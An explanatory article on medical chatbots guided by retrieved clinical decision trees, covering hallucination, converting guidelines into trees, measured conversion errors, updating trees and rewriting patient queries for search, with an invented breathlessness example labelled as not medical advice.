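# Guiding medical chatbots with retrieved clinical decision trees

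## What a tree-guided medical chatbot is

A tree-guided medical chatbot is a program that talks with a patient in ordinary language but takes its questions and final advice from a decision tree that medical experts wrote. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, handles the language. When the patient describes a complaint, the program searches a collection of trees for one that fits, asks that tree's questions in order, and gives the advice at the end of the branch that the answers lead to.

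Many people already ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms. OpenAI says over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, a figure repeated in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). The tree-guided design is meant to keep the chatbot's ease with everyday language while moving the medical decisions into a document that a clinician can read and correct.

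### What a language model does with a symptom

Developers make a large language model by training a program on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, then training it further to answer questions helpfully. Given a message about getting out of breath, the model builds a reply word by word, choosing each word for how well it continues the text so far. It doesn't look up facts unless developers add a step for that. The likely continuation is often true. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for lay readers, gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops before the year. The likely next word, "1776", is correct. When the context gives the model less to go on, it continues just as fluently, but what it writes may be false.

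Such an error is usually called a hallucination, a word that covers two faults that a medical chatbot's designers have to distinguish. A statement can be false about the world, as when the chatbot gives a drug dose that no textbook contains. It can also lack support in the material the model was working from, as when the chatbot refers to the patient's chest pain but the patient reported none. A home remedy that appears nowhere in the tree is a hallucination in this second sense even if it works. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar distinction between output that contradicts the prompt and output that contradicts the training data or reality.

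Kalai and colleagues also offer an explanation for why models guess. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. The analysis also applies to models that search before they answer, so giving a model good documents does not by itself stop it from guessing.

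A second weakness of chatbots is that they don't question patients thoroughly enough. A doctor who hears that someone is short of breath starts asking questions, but Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) complained in *MedDM* that ChatGPT asked about a few common symptoms and then gave a general answer. The American Academy of Family Physicians wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) that chatbots still need to get much better at drawing out information that patients may not realise is relevant. For example, few people who get short of breath on the stairs would think to mention swollen ankles.

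### Guidelines and the trees inside them

Doctors can find out what to ask from a clinical practice guideline, a published set of recommendations for diagnosing or treating a condition, written by an expert body. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* summarises the purpose of guidelines as better and safer care that costs less and varies less from one patient to the next. Guidelines often run to many pages of prose, but some of their content has the form of a decision tree, in which each possible answer to a question leads to another question or a recommendation. Each question is called a node, and each end point is called a leaf.

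The leaves of a tree depend on its purpose. A differential-diagnosis tree starts from a symptom and narrows down its possible causes, so its leaves name diseases, or tests that would distinguish two diseases. A treatment tree starts from a settled diagnosis and ends in drugs, procedures or follow-up. Li and colleagues' collection has 443 trees for diagnosis and 759 for treatment, and the mix differs sharply between hospital departments. Internal medicine, where patients arrive with unexplained symptoms, has 167 diagnostic trees and 36 treatment trees, while anaesthesiology has 28 diagnostic trees and 221 treatment trees.

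A triage tree ends in a level of care and a deadline. The word triage comes from the French *trier*, to sort (Naved and Luo, 2024, *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*), and the sorting does not require a diagnosis. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* gives the example of someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should get emergency care whatever the cause. It also argues that a diagnosis seems to be of little use to a layperson.

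This changes the order of the questions. A diagnostic tree can begin with whichever question best splits the possible causes. A triage tree normally begins with the most dangerous possibility and works down, so a "no" at one node means only that this danger looks unlikely and the questioning should continue. It also changes who can use the result. A leaf that says "order a blood test" is useful to a doctor but not to a person at home, who can act on "see a doctor today".

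### Retrieving a tree instead of a passage

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means searching a collection for relevant material and putting it in the language model's prompt before the model answers. Developers first build an index by dividing their documents into pieces and converting each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. When a user asks a question, the program converts it into an embedding in the same way and finds the pieces whose embeddings are nearest. The model then uses those pieces to answer the question.

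*Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) describes a typical medical use of retrieval-augmented generation. The system stores eye-care guidelines as images of single pages, finds the pages relevant to a question, and drafts a recommendation that a clinician or trainee can trace back to those pages.

That suits a clinician with a well-formed question, but a patient's complaint usually isn't one. If the search returns three good pages on breathlessness, the model has plenty of facts about asthma and heart failure but no instructions on what to find out first or when it has enough information. The model then has to make both decisions itself, although the designers wanted to control them.

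A decision tree sets out the conversation in advance. Each node contains the next question and the consequence of each answer, and the conversation stops at a leaf. The search has to find the right tree, because the program can follow only one, and if it chooses wrongly, every question that follows comes from the wrong tree. By contrast, a model that retrieves text passages can draw on five at once, and one irrelevant passage may do little harm. The program also has to keep track of which node it has reached from one message to the next, which a system that answers single questions doesn't need to do.

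### Where the idea came from

Nurses were following decision trees by telephone long before language models existed. A nurse listens to the caller, picks the protocol for that complaint and works through its questions from the most urgent level of care down to self-care at home. The first positive finding determines the advice, according to Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) in *ALLMTS*. Naved and Luo report that 95% of nurse call centres in the United States use the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, which have guided more than 200 million encounters there.

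Other services built their own. The Mayo Clinic's nurse software had 140 symptom algorithms, some with several hundred questions. When a caller had more than one symptom, the nurse chose the algorithm for the most urgent one (*Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation*). Australia's healthdirect line has about 400 guidelines. Their end points range from calling an ambulance, through seeing a doctor within 4 hours, 24 hours, 72 hours or two weeks, to self-care (*Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*).

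The nearest human counterpart to a tree-guided chatbot is a call handler at NHS 111, the British health line. The handlers are not clinicians. They follow linked algorithms called NHS Pathways, and their own contribution is to understand what callers mean. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* describes NHS Pathways as intended to assess symptoms and direct callers to care, not to diagnose them. A clinician can help or take over the call.

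Symptom checkers, the websites and apps that give advice on entered symptoms, began with the same kind of rules. In one product that Naved and Luo describe, the patient goes down a checklist and rules out one item at a time, and the first item that the patient cannot rule out determines the advice. Automation let patients get advice faster and anonymously, but without a professional who could explain a question or make sense of an odd answer. Most of the clinical evidence is still about such tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included four studies published between 2018 and 2024, all of which tested rule-based or decision-tree systems with no language processing.

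Meanwhile, researchers in medical computing were trying to make guidelines that a computer could run for doctors. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* dates the first attempts, ONCOCIN and HELP, to the early 1980s, and special-purpose languages such as Asbru, GLIF and PROforma to the late 1990s and after. Another well-known language, Arden Syntax, encodes one decision at a time, specifying when a rule becomes relevant, what conditions trigger it and what action follows. According to *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, the others can describe whole plans, with decisions and actions running in sequence or in parallel.

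Getting patient data into these programs was a persistent problem. Arden rules, for instance, relied on each site's own data definitions, so a rule written at one hospital was hard to reuse at another. A language model reduces this problem because it can work with conditions and patient descriptions written in plain English. *CPGPrompt* (2026) stores a guideline as a tree in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and at each node prompts a model with a yes/no question, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache. The program then follows the branch for that answer and logs the choice.

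The idea of holding a conversation about a decision tree, rather than just running it, came from customer support. In *End-to-End Learning of Flowchart Grounded Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2021), Raghu, Agarwal and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and IBM Research wanted a program that could troubleshoot a laptop or a car by following a flowchart. They built a dataset, FloDial, of 2,738 dialogues on 12 flowcharts. They wrote an outline for each route through a chart, paid online workers to rephrase every line, and combined the results into 1,369 dialogues. They made the other half by swapping the paraphrases around. A manual check found that one worker had rephrased a question about an open circuit as a question about a closed one, which silently swaps the yes and no branches. This type of error matters much more in medicine.

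At each turn, their model, FLONET, compares the conversation so far with the route leading to every node and retrieves the best match rather than the whole chart. If the user needs something explained, it may instead retrieve an entry from a list of frequently asked questions. It then passes the retrieved text to GPT-2, an early language model, which writes the reply. FLONET retrieved the wrong item in 17.2% of validation examples on charts it had trained on and 46% on unfamiliar charts. When it missed a node on a familiar chart, 68% of the time it retrieved a sibling, a node reached from the same question by a different answer. So it had usually found the right question but misinterpreted the user's answer. GPT-2 is far smaller than current models, and we can infer little about them from these error rates, but interpreting the user's answer is still a separate problem from finding the place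 in the tree.

### MedDM and TriageMD

Researchers at East China University of Science and Technology and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released MedDM in December 2023. Its main part is a library of 1,202 trees covering 12 hospital departments, which the team extracted from flowcharts in medical books and guidelines. Each tree's root names a symptom or disease, its condition nodes hold questions in plain language, and its leaves are action nodes. The team also designed a dialogue system that uses the library. ChatGPT rewrites the conversation so far in more professional terms, and an embedding search finds the closest tree. An engine then prompts the language model with one condition at a time, and the model outputs whether the patient meets it: yes, no or unable to determine. If the output is "unable to determine", the system asks the patient a question. If the patient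 doesn't know either, the engine writes out the rest of that branch as nested if-then text, and the model uses it to reason about possible diagnoses. The team illustrated the dialogue system with a sample conversation and did not report a test of it.

TriageMD comes from the University of California San Diego, with co-authors at several hospitals, Google Research and the University of Washington. Liu, Yu and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, and *Nature Health* published the work in 2026. Its library holds 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's *Family Medical Guide*, a 2011 book for households. The book's charts were for self-diagnosis, so the team edited the end points to give clear actions. The system has three components, called agents, that each use a language model. The retrieval agent takes the patient's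 age, sex and main concern, uses embeddings to shortlist charts, and has the model choose one. If none fits, it returns "no flowchart available" and the system tells the patient to seek medical attention. The decision agent judges whether a reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds unsure. The system moves on only after a definite yes or no. The chat agent words the next question or the final advice. TriageMD looks up the flowcharts while it runs, so a clinic could edit one without retraining anything. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* mistakenly describes the chatbot as trained on them.

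Some systems run a triage tree without any conversation. Janiszewski and colleagues, working as development partner to the owner of the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, built one that applies 314 of those protocols to a note a nurse has already written. It counts anything the note omits as absent. That is reasonable for a structured note, but a patient whose first message doesn't mention fever may still have one, so the program has to ask.

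### The running example: an invented patient

The patient, the tree and the recommendations here are invented to illustrate the procedure, and none of it is medical advice. The patient writes:

> I get puffed on the stairs, no chest pain really, ankles a bit fat since last week

The library contains a triage tree for breathlessness:

1. Did it come on suddenly? Yes: emergency care. No: question 2.
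2. Is there chest pain? Yes: emergency care. No: question 3.
3. Are the ankles swollen? Yes: see a doctor within a day. No: question 4.
4. Is there fever or a cough? Yes: see a doctor soon. No: book a routine appointment.

The first two questions check for red flags, which are findings that call for urgent care regardless of the other answers. A person comparing the message with the tree would probably choose "within a day". A program needs more steps to reach that answer, and it can make a mistake at any of them.

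Before the patient writes anything, someone has to turn a guideline into this tree without losing or reversing a branch. The system then rewrites the patient's query, replacing "puffed" and "a bit fat" with words closer to those in the library. Next, it has to retrieve the breathlessness tree rather than one for swollen ankles, which also fits the message.

Navigation, the movement from node to node, begins at question 1, which the message does not settle because "since last week" may refer to the ankles, the breathlessness or both. In some designs a controller, which is ordinary program code, records the current node and decides which moves are allowed; in others the language model does this itself. Each answer also has to be interpreted. "No chest pain really" could be a plain no or a hesitant yes, which would call for an ambulance. Once the program reaches a leaf, the model has to word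 the advice in a friendly way while keeping "within a day" clear. Before real patients use the system, its developers have to test it on cases like this one, for which they already know the correct leaf.

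## Turning guidelines into trees a model can follow

Some guidelines print their decision tree as a flowchart, which a program has to read correctly from the image. In others, the tree is scattered across paragraphs, tables and footnotes, so someone first has to decide what the tree is, and trained people often disagree about that.

### Reading a tree from a drawing

To build the MedDM library, Li and colleagues collected about 5,000 textbooks, guidelines and expert consensus documents, converted every page to an image, and used layout-analysis software to cut out the figures. This gave them about 100,000 images. A trained detector kept only those with at least eight flowchart shapes, which left about 2,200. Five graduate students then reviewed these by hand, keeping a chart if it started with a symptom or disease, ended with a diagnosis or treatment, was detailed and clear, and contained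 only standard shapes. The charts that passed became the library's 1,202 trees.

Reading a chart takes four steps. The detector finds the boxes, diamonds and arrows. The program blanks out those shapes, leaving only the connecting lines, and works out where each line starts and ends. Text-recognition software reads the words, in Chinese or English. Finally, the program reassembles the chart, starting at the top of the page. It places each piece of text in the box that surrounds it, finds the nearest line, follows it to its other end and links the nearest shape there.

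The lines connecting a flowchart's boxes are the risky part to convert, and Li and colleagues write that existing flowchart-recognition models still handle them poorly. A misread word usually produces an odd-looking question, which a checker will notice, but a line attached to the wrong box produces a readable tree that leads some patients to the wrong advice.

Eight graduate students therefore compared the results with the original drawings. Each took an eighth of the charts and checked the wording, the number of nodes and every connection, then swapped with a partner for a second round. Seven students checked again after the program converted the charts into trees. Li and colleagues consider the charts accurate after the two rounds but don't give an error rate. They also say that the checking demanded little of the staff. That is reasonable for checking a copy, but the students did not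 judge whether the original drawings were good medicine.

A language model that accepts images can now replace most of these steps. The low back pain guideline, one of three in *CPGPrompt*, comes with an official care-pathway diagram. The team gave the diagram directly to a model, which wrote the tree, and people then checked it.

### Writing a tree from prose

The other two guidelines in CPGPrompt, on headache and prostate cancer, are written as prose. A person first picked out the passages on diagnosis, risk and referral. The team then prompted the model to rewrite the logic of these passages as JSON, with set fields for each node's name, criteria and action. They split long passages into segments, had the model write a small tree for each, and merged them into one tree.

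The model produced two kinds of node. A single-feature node checks for one feature, such as a thunderclap headache, which leads straight to the emergency department. A multi-criteria node counts how many of the listed features are present. A diagnosis of migraine, for example, needs at least two of three. People compared every finished tree with its guideline, and when they found a fault in the logic, they changed the prompt and generated the tree again.

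In *Text2MDT*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well models perform this kind of conversion. They took passages from Chinese textbooks and more than 100 Chinese guidelines, and people drew up trees for 500 of the passages. The trees average fewer than four nodes. One passage, from an epilepsy guideline, covers people with generalised tonic-clonic seizures. The first question in its tree is whether the drug valproic acid is suitable. If it is, the doctor prescribes it. If not, the next question is whether the patient has myoclonic seizures or suspected juvenile myoclonic epilepsy.

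Even on passages like this, people found it hard to agree on the tree. Two annotators worked on each text independently, and Zhu and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.83 for the individual facts in a passage but 0.37 for the trees. The annotators then discussed their differences, and medical experts made the final decision. The benchmark excludes passages that stayed ambiguous.

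The best model reproduced 49% of the test trees exactly. *FT-MDT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) raised this to 55% with a better training method, and to 56% with a different base model. These models are small by current standards, and an exact match is a strict test. In one failure, the model left a decongestant out of one node and a fever medicine out of another, and the whole tree counted as wrong. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the low agreement between annotators suggests that one paragraph can support more than one reasonable tree, so someone would still have to choose between them.

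Real guidelines are also far longer than a paragraph, and a branch that begins in the text on one page may continue in a table on another. *Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) has a model label each page as decision content or background, then group the decision pages into chunks. The model looks one page ahead before ending a chunk, to avoid separating a heading from its text or splitting a table. It also identifies the points where each chunk's logic begins and ends, and builds a small graph between them. A program then joins the graphs where they meet.

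Definitions cause a similar problem, because a guideline may define a term in one section and use it in another. In *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*, Zhou and Chen (2026) first have a model scan the whole document and compile a glossary. When the model later extracts the rules from a section, it gets the relevant definitions along with the text.

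*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) also starts with vocabulary. It uses cancer guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The model first lists the medical terms, then the relations between them, and finally writes the rules in a logic language called answer set programming. Each step produces a file that a clinician can read and correct before an error spreads to the next step.

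### Choosing a format

Li and colleagues put a tree into a prompt as if/elif/else text, where "elif" is short for "else if". In that form, the invented breathlessness tree from the running example looks like this:

```
Breathlessness
if it came on suddenly:
    emergency care
elif there is chest pain:
    emergency care
elif the ankles are swollen:
    see a doctor within a day
elif there is fever or a cough:
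    see a doctor soon
else:
    book a routine appointment
```

Whoever follows this text stops at the first condition that holds, so the order of the lines affects the medical advice. If someone swapped the lines for chest pain and swollen ankles, a patient with both symptoms would be told to get care "within a day" instead of emergency care.

The conditions here are in plain language. Text2MDT instead breaks conditions into triples of subject, relation and object, so swollen ankles become (patient, clinical feature, swollen ankles), and fever or a cough becomes two triples joined by "or". Triples are convenient for scoring because a program can compare them exactly. But each node can use only one connective, "and" or "or", so a single node can't express a condition that needs both. For example, NICE recommends considering an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have weight loss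 and any one of seven other symptoms. "At least two of three" also needs both connectives, because it means A and B, or A and C, or B and C.

Li and colleagues chose plain language because current models can understand it, and clinicians can read it too. But a single question can contain a hidden calculation. If a node's question is "Does the patient have at least two of these three features?", the language model has to do the counting. CPGPrompt avoids this by asking about each feature separately and applying the threshold in code. Zhou and Chen's graph has an "at least k" operator for the same purpose. It seems best to use plain language for each fact and code to combine them.

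Another choice is how many branches a node may have. MedDM allows several, so a question about how long a symptom has lasted can have one branch for each period. The TriageMD charts that Liu and colleagues use allow only yes and no. Yes/no nodes are easy to check, but the patient may have to answer more of them, and Liu and colleagues list the yes/no restriction as a limitation. They suggest adding a third branch for patients who aren't sure, which could lead to one of the existing branches, a different question or a referral to a clinician. In the running example, "no chest pain really" might follow this third branch.

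If/elif/else text works well when the language model reads the whole tree at once. A graph in code is more convenient for a program that moves through the tree one node at a time. TriageMD stores its charts as Python graphs, with separate node types for questions, end points, links to other charts and the short explanations that precede those links. Liu and colleagues chose code partly because earlier research had found that language models understand code-like formats better. A library can use more than one form. MedDM stores each node with the identifiers of its parent and children, and an algorithm generates the if/elif/else text from these records.

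Flowcharts also contain structures that a tree can't have. A doctor following a chart may have to treat, reassess and go back to an earlier box, and a program that followed the arrows could loop forever. To remove such loops, Li and colleagues' program follows every path and checks for nodes it has already passed. When it finds one, it replaces the link back with a copy of the node. Charts also often have several arrows leading to one end point, and the program gives each arrow its own copy of that end point. "Emergency care" appears twice in the text above, where a flowchart would probably show one box with two arrows.

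Copies are easy to follow but awkward to edit, since anyone who changes the advice has to find them all. Kilic and colleagues, like Zhou and Chen, instead merge nodes that mean the same thing. This risks merging nodes that only look alike, so Zhou and Chen tell their model to keep conditions with different thresholds apart.

### What goes wrong in conversion

People who checked CPGPrompt's trees found that the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a node required or combined related assessments. It was also less reliable with time conditions than with symptoms. The back-pain guideline, for example, separates a first episode within the past 12 weeks from pain that hasn't improved after one to six weeks, so a tree without the time limits would treat two groups of patients as one.

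*CPGPrompt* calls the inaccuracies in its counting nodes small, but small inaccuracies can have large effects in a triage tree. If "two of three" becomes "three of three", patients with exactly two features pass to the next, less urgent question, and nothing in the conversation looks wrong. If the first line of the breathlessness tree lost the word "suddenly", the tree would send every breathless patient to emergency care.

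Gupta and colleagues had three clinicians compare every generated rule with the original recommendation. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent", in an otherwise sensible rule. The model also lost the order of procedures. When the guideline recommended offering a particular CT scan before draining the bile duct, the model never represented the drainage as a separate step. Invented content was rare. The only case in the pancreatic cancer rules was "pancreatic protocol CT" where the guideline had "CT", probably because the longer phrase appeared often in the surrounding text. Reviewers who look mainly for hallucinations would therefore miss most of the faults. Omitting "urgent" matters more in a triage tree, where the advice is entirely about urgency, than in a treatment tree, where the rule still names the right test.

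Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, report far fewer faults. They used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into trees for a benchmark, and listed every pathway from root to leaf, 42,353 in all. For the pathways from a sample of 500 guidelines, they put the share with problems below 0.5%. Other projects that converted guidelines automatically got much worse results:

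| Source | What they checked | Result | Does the figure count omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pathways from 500 guidelines | Under 0.5% faulty | Not missing pathways |
| Zhou and Chen | 276 rules from three radiology guidelines | 3.6% without support in the source | No |
| Kilic and colleagues | Links in the graph of one prostate guideline | 31% of links wrong, 12.5% of true links missing | Yes |
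| Gupta and colleagues | Rules for lung cancer | About 45% not fully correct | Yes |
| *FT-MDT* | Whole trees from short passages | 45% not an exact match | Yes |

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Chen and colleagues looked for contradictions, unsupported logic and mismatches between a pathway and the patient case written from it. A language model did part of the inspection, with human review. They don't present their pathways as a complete set, so a branch that the model never extracted would not count as an error. They also left out guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts. Gupta and colleagues' clinicians, by contrast, marked a rule down for one missing qualifier and counted recommendations that had produced no rule. The 0.5% figure is good evidence that a current model rarely writes a pathway that contradicts its guideline, but it doesn't show how much of the guideline's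 content reaches the tree.

The results also suggest that checkers should focus on how facts are connected, because models now copy single facts almost perfectly and make most of their mistakes in joining them. Zhou and Chen found support in the guidelines for 489 of 490 individual conditions, but for only 266 of the 276 rules that connect them. Kilic and colleagues recovered 93.8% of the nodes in their guideline, but nearly a third of the links they drew were wrong. (An earlier method got about 80% of its links wrong.) Text2MDT's annotators also disagreed about how to join facts.

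The risk of error grows with each rule along a branch. If 3.6% of rules are wrong and the errors are independent, a patient whose route uses three rules has about a 10% chance of meeting at least one wrong rule (1 − 0.964³ ≈ 0.10). Checking a sample of rules estimates that risk but doesn't remove it. For a chatbot that patients will use, someone has to check every branch, and Gupta and colleagues likewise conclude that expert review must remain part of any safe deployment.

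### What a correct conversion cannot repair

Even a tree that accurately reproduces its guideline can contain outdated advice if the guideline is old. TriageMD's charts date from 2011, and all three of CPGPrompt's guidelines date from 2015. Li and colleagues warn that MedDM's trees may contain errors and outdated knowledge, even though the sources are authoritative. Liu and colleagues edited TriageMD's charts, mainly to adapt them from a book to a chatbot. They split a chart on infertility into one for men and one for women, removed references to other pages, and dealt with three charts that only referred to another chart. These edits don't identify advice that has changed since 2011, so a clinician has to check the charts for it.

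Chen and colleagues note that the recommended pathway can also depend on the region and the resources available there. Zhou and Chen's three guidelines cover kidney cysts (Canada), ovarian masses (United States) and thyroid nodules (South Korea). Mixing countries doesn't matter when testing conversion, but it does in a chatbot, because a search by similarity of meaning may well pick the tree whose wording is closest to the patient's, even if it was written for a different health system. The simplest protection is to label every tree with its country and let the program search only those that apply.

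Two guidelines for the same country can still contradict each other, and little research covers how a tree library should handle this. *MedGuideX* (2026), which converts recommendations into trees and then into Python functions, removes near-duplicates, meaning recommendations with very similar populations, conditions and actions. This filter would tend to keep two recommendations that give opposite advice for the same patients, because their actions differ. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), which compares guidelines run by language models with guidelines run by fixed rules, mentions a conflict solver by Xie and Du from the same year. Until such tools have been shown to work, a clinician has to choose between the two trees before either goes into the library.

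Some recommendations don't fit into a tree. MedGuideX discards any that lack a concrete clinical action or can't be written as a condition and an action. Gupta and colleagues' model produced no rule for a statement that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a type of scan, and that omission harms no patient. Omissions matter more when a guideline leaves a decision to the doctor's judgement. Cases that called for judgement or depended on subtle cues were consistently hard for CPGPrompt, and its team expects that people will still have to handle some of them. If the converter drops such a recommendation, the tree looks complete and the patient gets advice from the remaining branches. A leaf labelled "a clinician needs to decide this" would at least make the gap visible.

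Patients with several conditions are even harder to handle, because a tree normally begins with one complaint. The patient in the running example might have had lung disease for years and always get out of breath on the stairs. The breathlessness tree has no question about what is normal for this patient. A second tree, for people with lung disease, might include one, but it could also lead to different advice. For triage, a chatbot can follow both trees and use the more urgent result, much as the Mayo Clinic's telephone nurses chose the algorithm for the most urgent symptom. This rule doesn't work for treatment, because nobody can rank two drugs by urgency, and one may be unsafe with the other.

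The conversion studies provide little evidence about such patients. Each CPGPrompt test case came from a single guideline's tree. Text2MDT's trees stop at the first decision, although Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real care continues with further assessments and decisions. *FT-MDT* reports that models often produce incomplete or wrong trees when a text describes several treatment paths without clearly separating them.

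### Keeping the trees up to date

NICE published its guideline on recognising suspected cancer in 2015 and updated it in early 2026. A tree made from it in 2025 may already be wrong in places, and nothing in the tree would show this. To check for such errors, the library's editors need to know which edition each tree came from and which passage each node came from.

Several of the 2026 systems record the guideline text behind their output. Zhou and Chen attach the supporting text to every conclusion in their graph. Kilic and colleagues record the guideline chunk each node came from and aim to preserve that record when they merge graphs. Gupta and colleagues number their rules in NICE's style, such as 1.1.4, so an editor can go straight to the rule if NICE changes the matching recommendation. They also save each conversion's settings, including the language model used, with its output.

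These records make an update possible, but the published tests all measure a first conversion. A language model may word or arrange a tree differently each time it runs. If the editors convert the whole new edition from scratch, they may find changes in branches where the guideline hasn't changed, and they then have to check everything again. It's safer to compare the two editions of the guideline first, convert only the passages that differ, and have a clinician approve each change to the tree. The editors should also keep the old version, and the chatbot should log which version it used in each conversation. Otherwise, someone investigating a complaint later can't tell whether the patient got bad advice because the tree was wrong or because the chatbot didn't follow it.

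Guideline publishers could remove some of this work. Gupta and colleagues suggest that NICE run automatic conversion while drafting a guideline, because recommendations that convert badly are often vague or inconsistently worded. In the breathlessness tree, for instance, "See a doctor soon" gives no deadline. The converter would have to invent one, but the people who wrote the recommendation could easily add it.

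## Rewriting the patient's words for the search

Once the library is built, the program has to find the tree that fits a patient's message, but trees and messages rarely use the same vocabulary. The patient in the running example is "puffed" and has "fat" ankles, where a guideline might use the terms "exertional dyspnoea" and "peripheral oedema". Seiffe, Marten and colleagues (2020), in *From Witch's Shot to Music Making Bones*, had two medical students mark the lay and technical expressions in posts from a German patient forum. The posts contained 1,246 different lay expressions but only 376 technical ones. Some lay expressions, such as the German "witch's shot" for lumbago (lower back pain), give no hint of their medical meaning.

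Patients also tend to describe a problem instead of naming it. For *Am I eligible?* (2025), Aguiar, Zweigenbaum and Naderi rewrote 50 medical case summaries as patients might tell them, so that "hearing loss" became "I could not hear as well as I used to". The patient versions were longer but contained fewer recognised medical terms. Four language models then judged whether each patient was eligible for certain clinical trials. Their F1 scores, which fall with both missed matches and false ones, ranged from 56.5 to 71.8 on the patients' wording and from 64.7 to 73.1 on the medical wording. The best model scored only slightly lower on the patients' wording, so a good language model can largely handle lay wording when it reads the whole text.

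An embedding search is more easily led to the wrong results because it reduces the whole text to one list of numbers. In an example from *DR.EHR* (2025), a general-purpose embedding model searched a patient's records for "hypertension" and ranked the passage containing the abbreviation "HTN" 15th, while a model trained for medical records ranked it first.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *SATIR* that similarity searches capture the topic of a text well but treat negation, timing and numerical limits as soft signals. Even after a perfect rewrite, a message that mentions chest pain only to rule it out may therefore pull the search towards a chest-pain tree.

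### MedDM's rewriting step

In MedDM, ChatGPT rewrites the whole dialogue before each search. Li and colleagues call the original dialogue D and the rewrite D′. The search compares D′ with every tree by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and retrieves the tree with the highest score:

retrieved tree = the tree *t* for which cos(D′, *t*) is largest

Because the query contains the whole dialogue, the patient's later answers can improve the search. But the model writes a new D′ each time, so it can lose a detail in the fifth rewrite that it kept in the first.

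Li and colleagues added the step because patients' spoken language doesn't match the medical terms in the trees. The reason is sensible, but they report no comparison of searches with D and with D′, so the evidence for and against rewriting has to come from other medical systems.

### Ways to prepare the query

A designer has at least six options. Applied to the running example, they might send the following to the search:

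| Option | What the search receives |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | The message as the patient typed it |
| Lay-to-clinical vocabulary | Breathlessness; ankle swelling; chest pain (doubtful) |
| Model rewrite | "Breathless on stairs and slight ankle swelling, one or both since last week. Probably no chest pain." |
| Several rewrites | The rewrite above and two differently worded ones, each searched separately |
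| Hypothetical document | An imagined guideline passage, such as "Breathlessness with swollen ankles may be due to fluid retention" |
| Clarifying question first | The message plus the patient's answer to "Did the breathlessness start last week too?" |

*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes software for Noora Health, a non-profit that answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month from families in India over WhatsApp. The non-profit's clinicians wrote a vocabulary that maps 745 patient phrasings to 184 standard symptoms. A language model picks the symptoms that match a message, and fixed rules then determine whether to flag it to the nurses as an emergency. On 427 test messages, the software caught 81% of real emergencies, compared with 57% for an older system. The vocabulary doesn't explain the improvement,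 because a model given the same rules without the separate symptom step caught 84%, and the difference between 81% and 84% could be due to chance.

The vocabulary's main advantage is that clinicians can see and correct each mapping. Its main weakness is that it covers only what someone thought to include. One woman wrote, "The operation date has passed and 9 months have been completed." The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy, so the system extracted no symptom and missed the emergency.

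Vocabularies can also help a search directly. *CliniQ* (2025) tested keyword search on patient records and added related terms from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. Scores for finding synonyms and narrower terms each rose by 8%, on a measure that gives more credit to correct results ranked nearer the top. Another option is to run keyword and embedding searches together. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) do this in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* because the messages they handle are short and vague and often mix languages.

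In *PICOs-RAG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested having a model rewrite 500 questions from Chinese medical forums before the search. The model first expands each question into professional language, then extracts the patient's details, the treatment in question, any comparison and the outcome of interest. Only this extract goes to the search. One person asked about a four-year-old nephew with a stuffy nose. Searching with the original wording returned the record of a 69-year-old man with heart disease, while searching with the extract returned material on sinusitis.

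With the language model Baichuan2-13B, the share of answers that matched the forum's chosen best answer rose from 78.6% to 84.8%. But when Sun and colleagues searched with the full expanded text, the share was 70.4%, lower than with the patient's own words. Extra sentences in a rewrite seem to add noise. These figures measure final answers, which a language model judged, and the answering model also received the rewritten question, so they don't isolate the effect on the search. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found consistent gains from rewriting only when the system also filtered out irrelevant passages.

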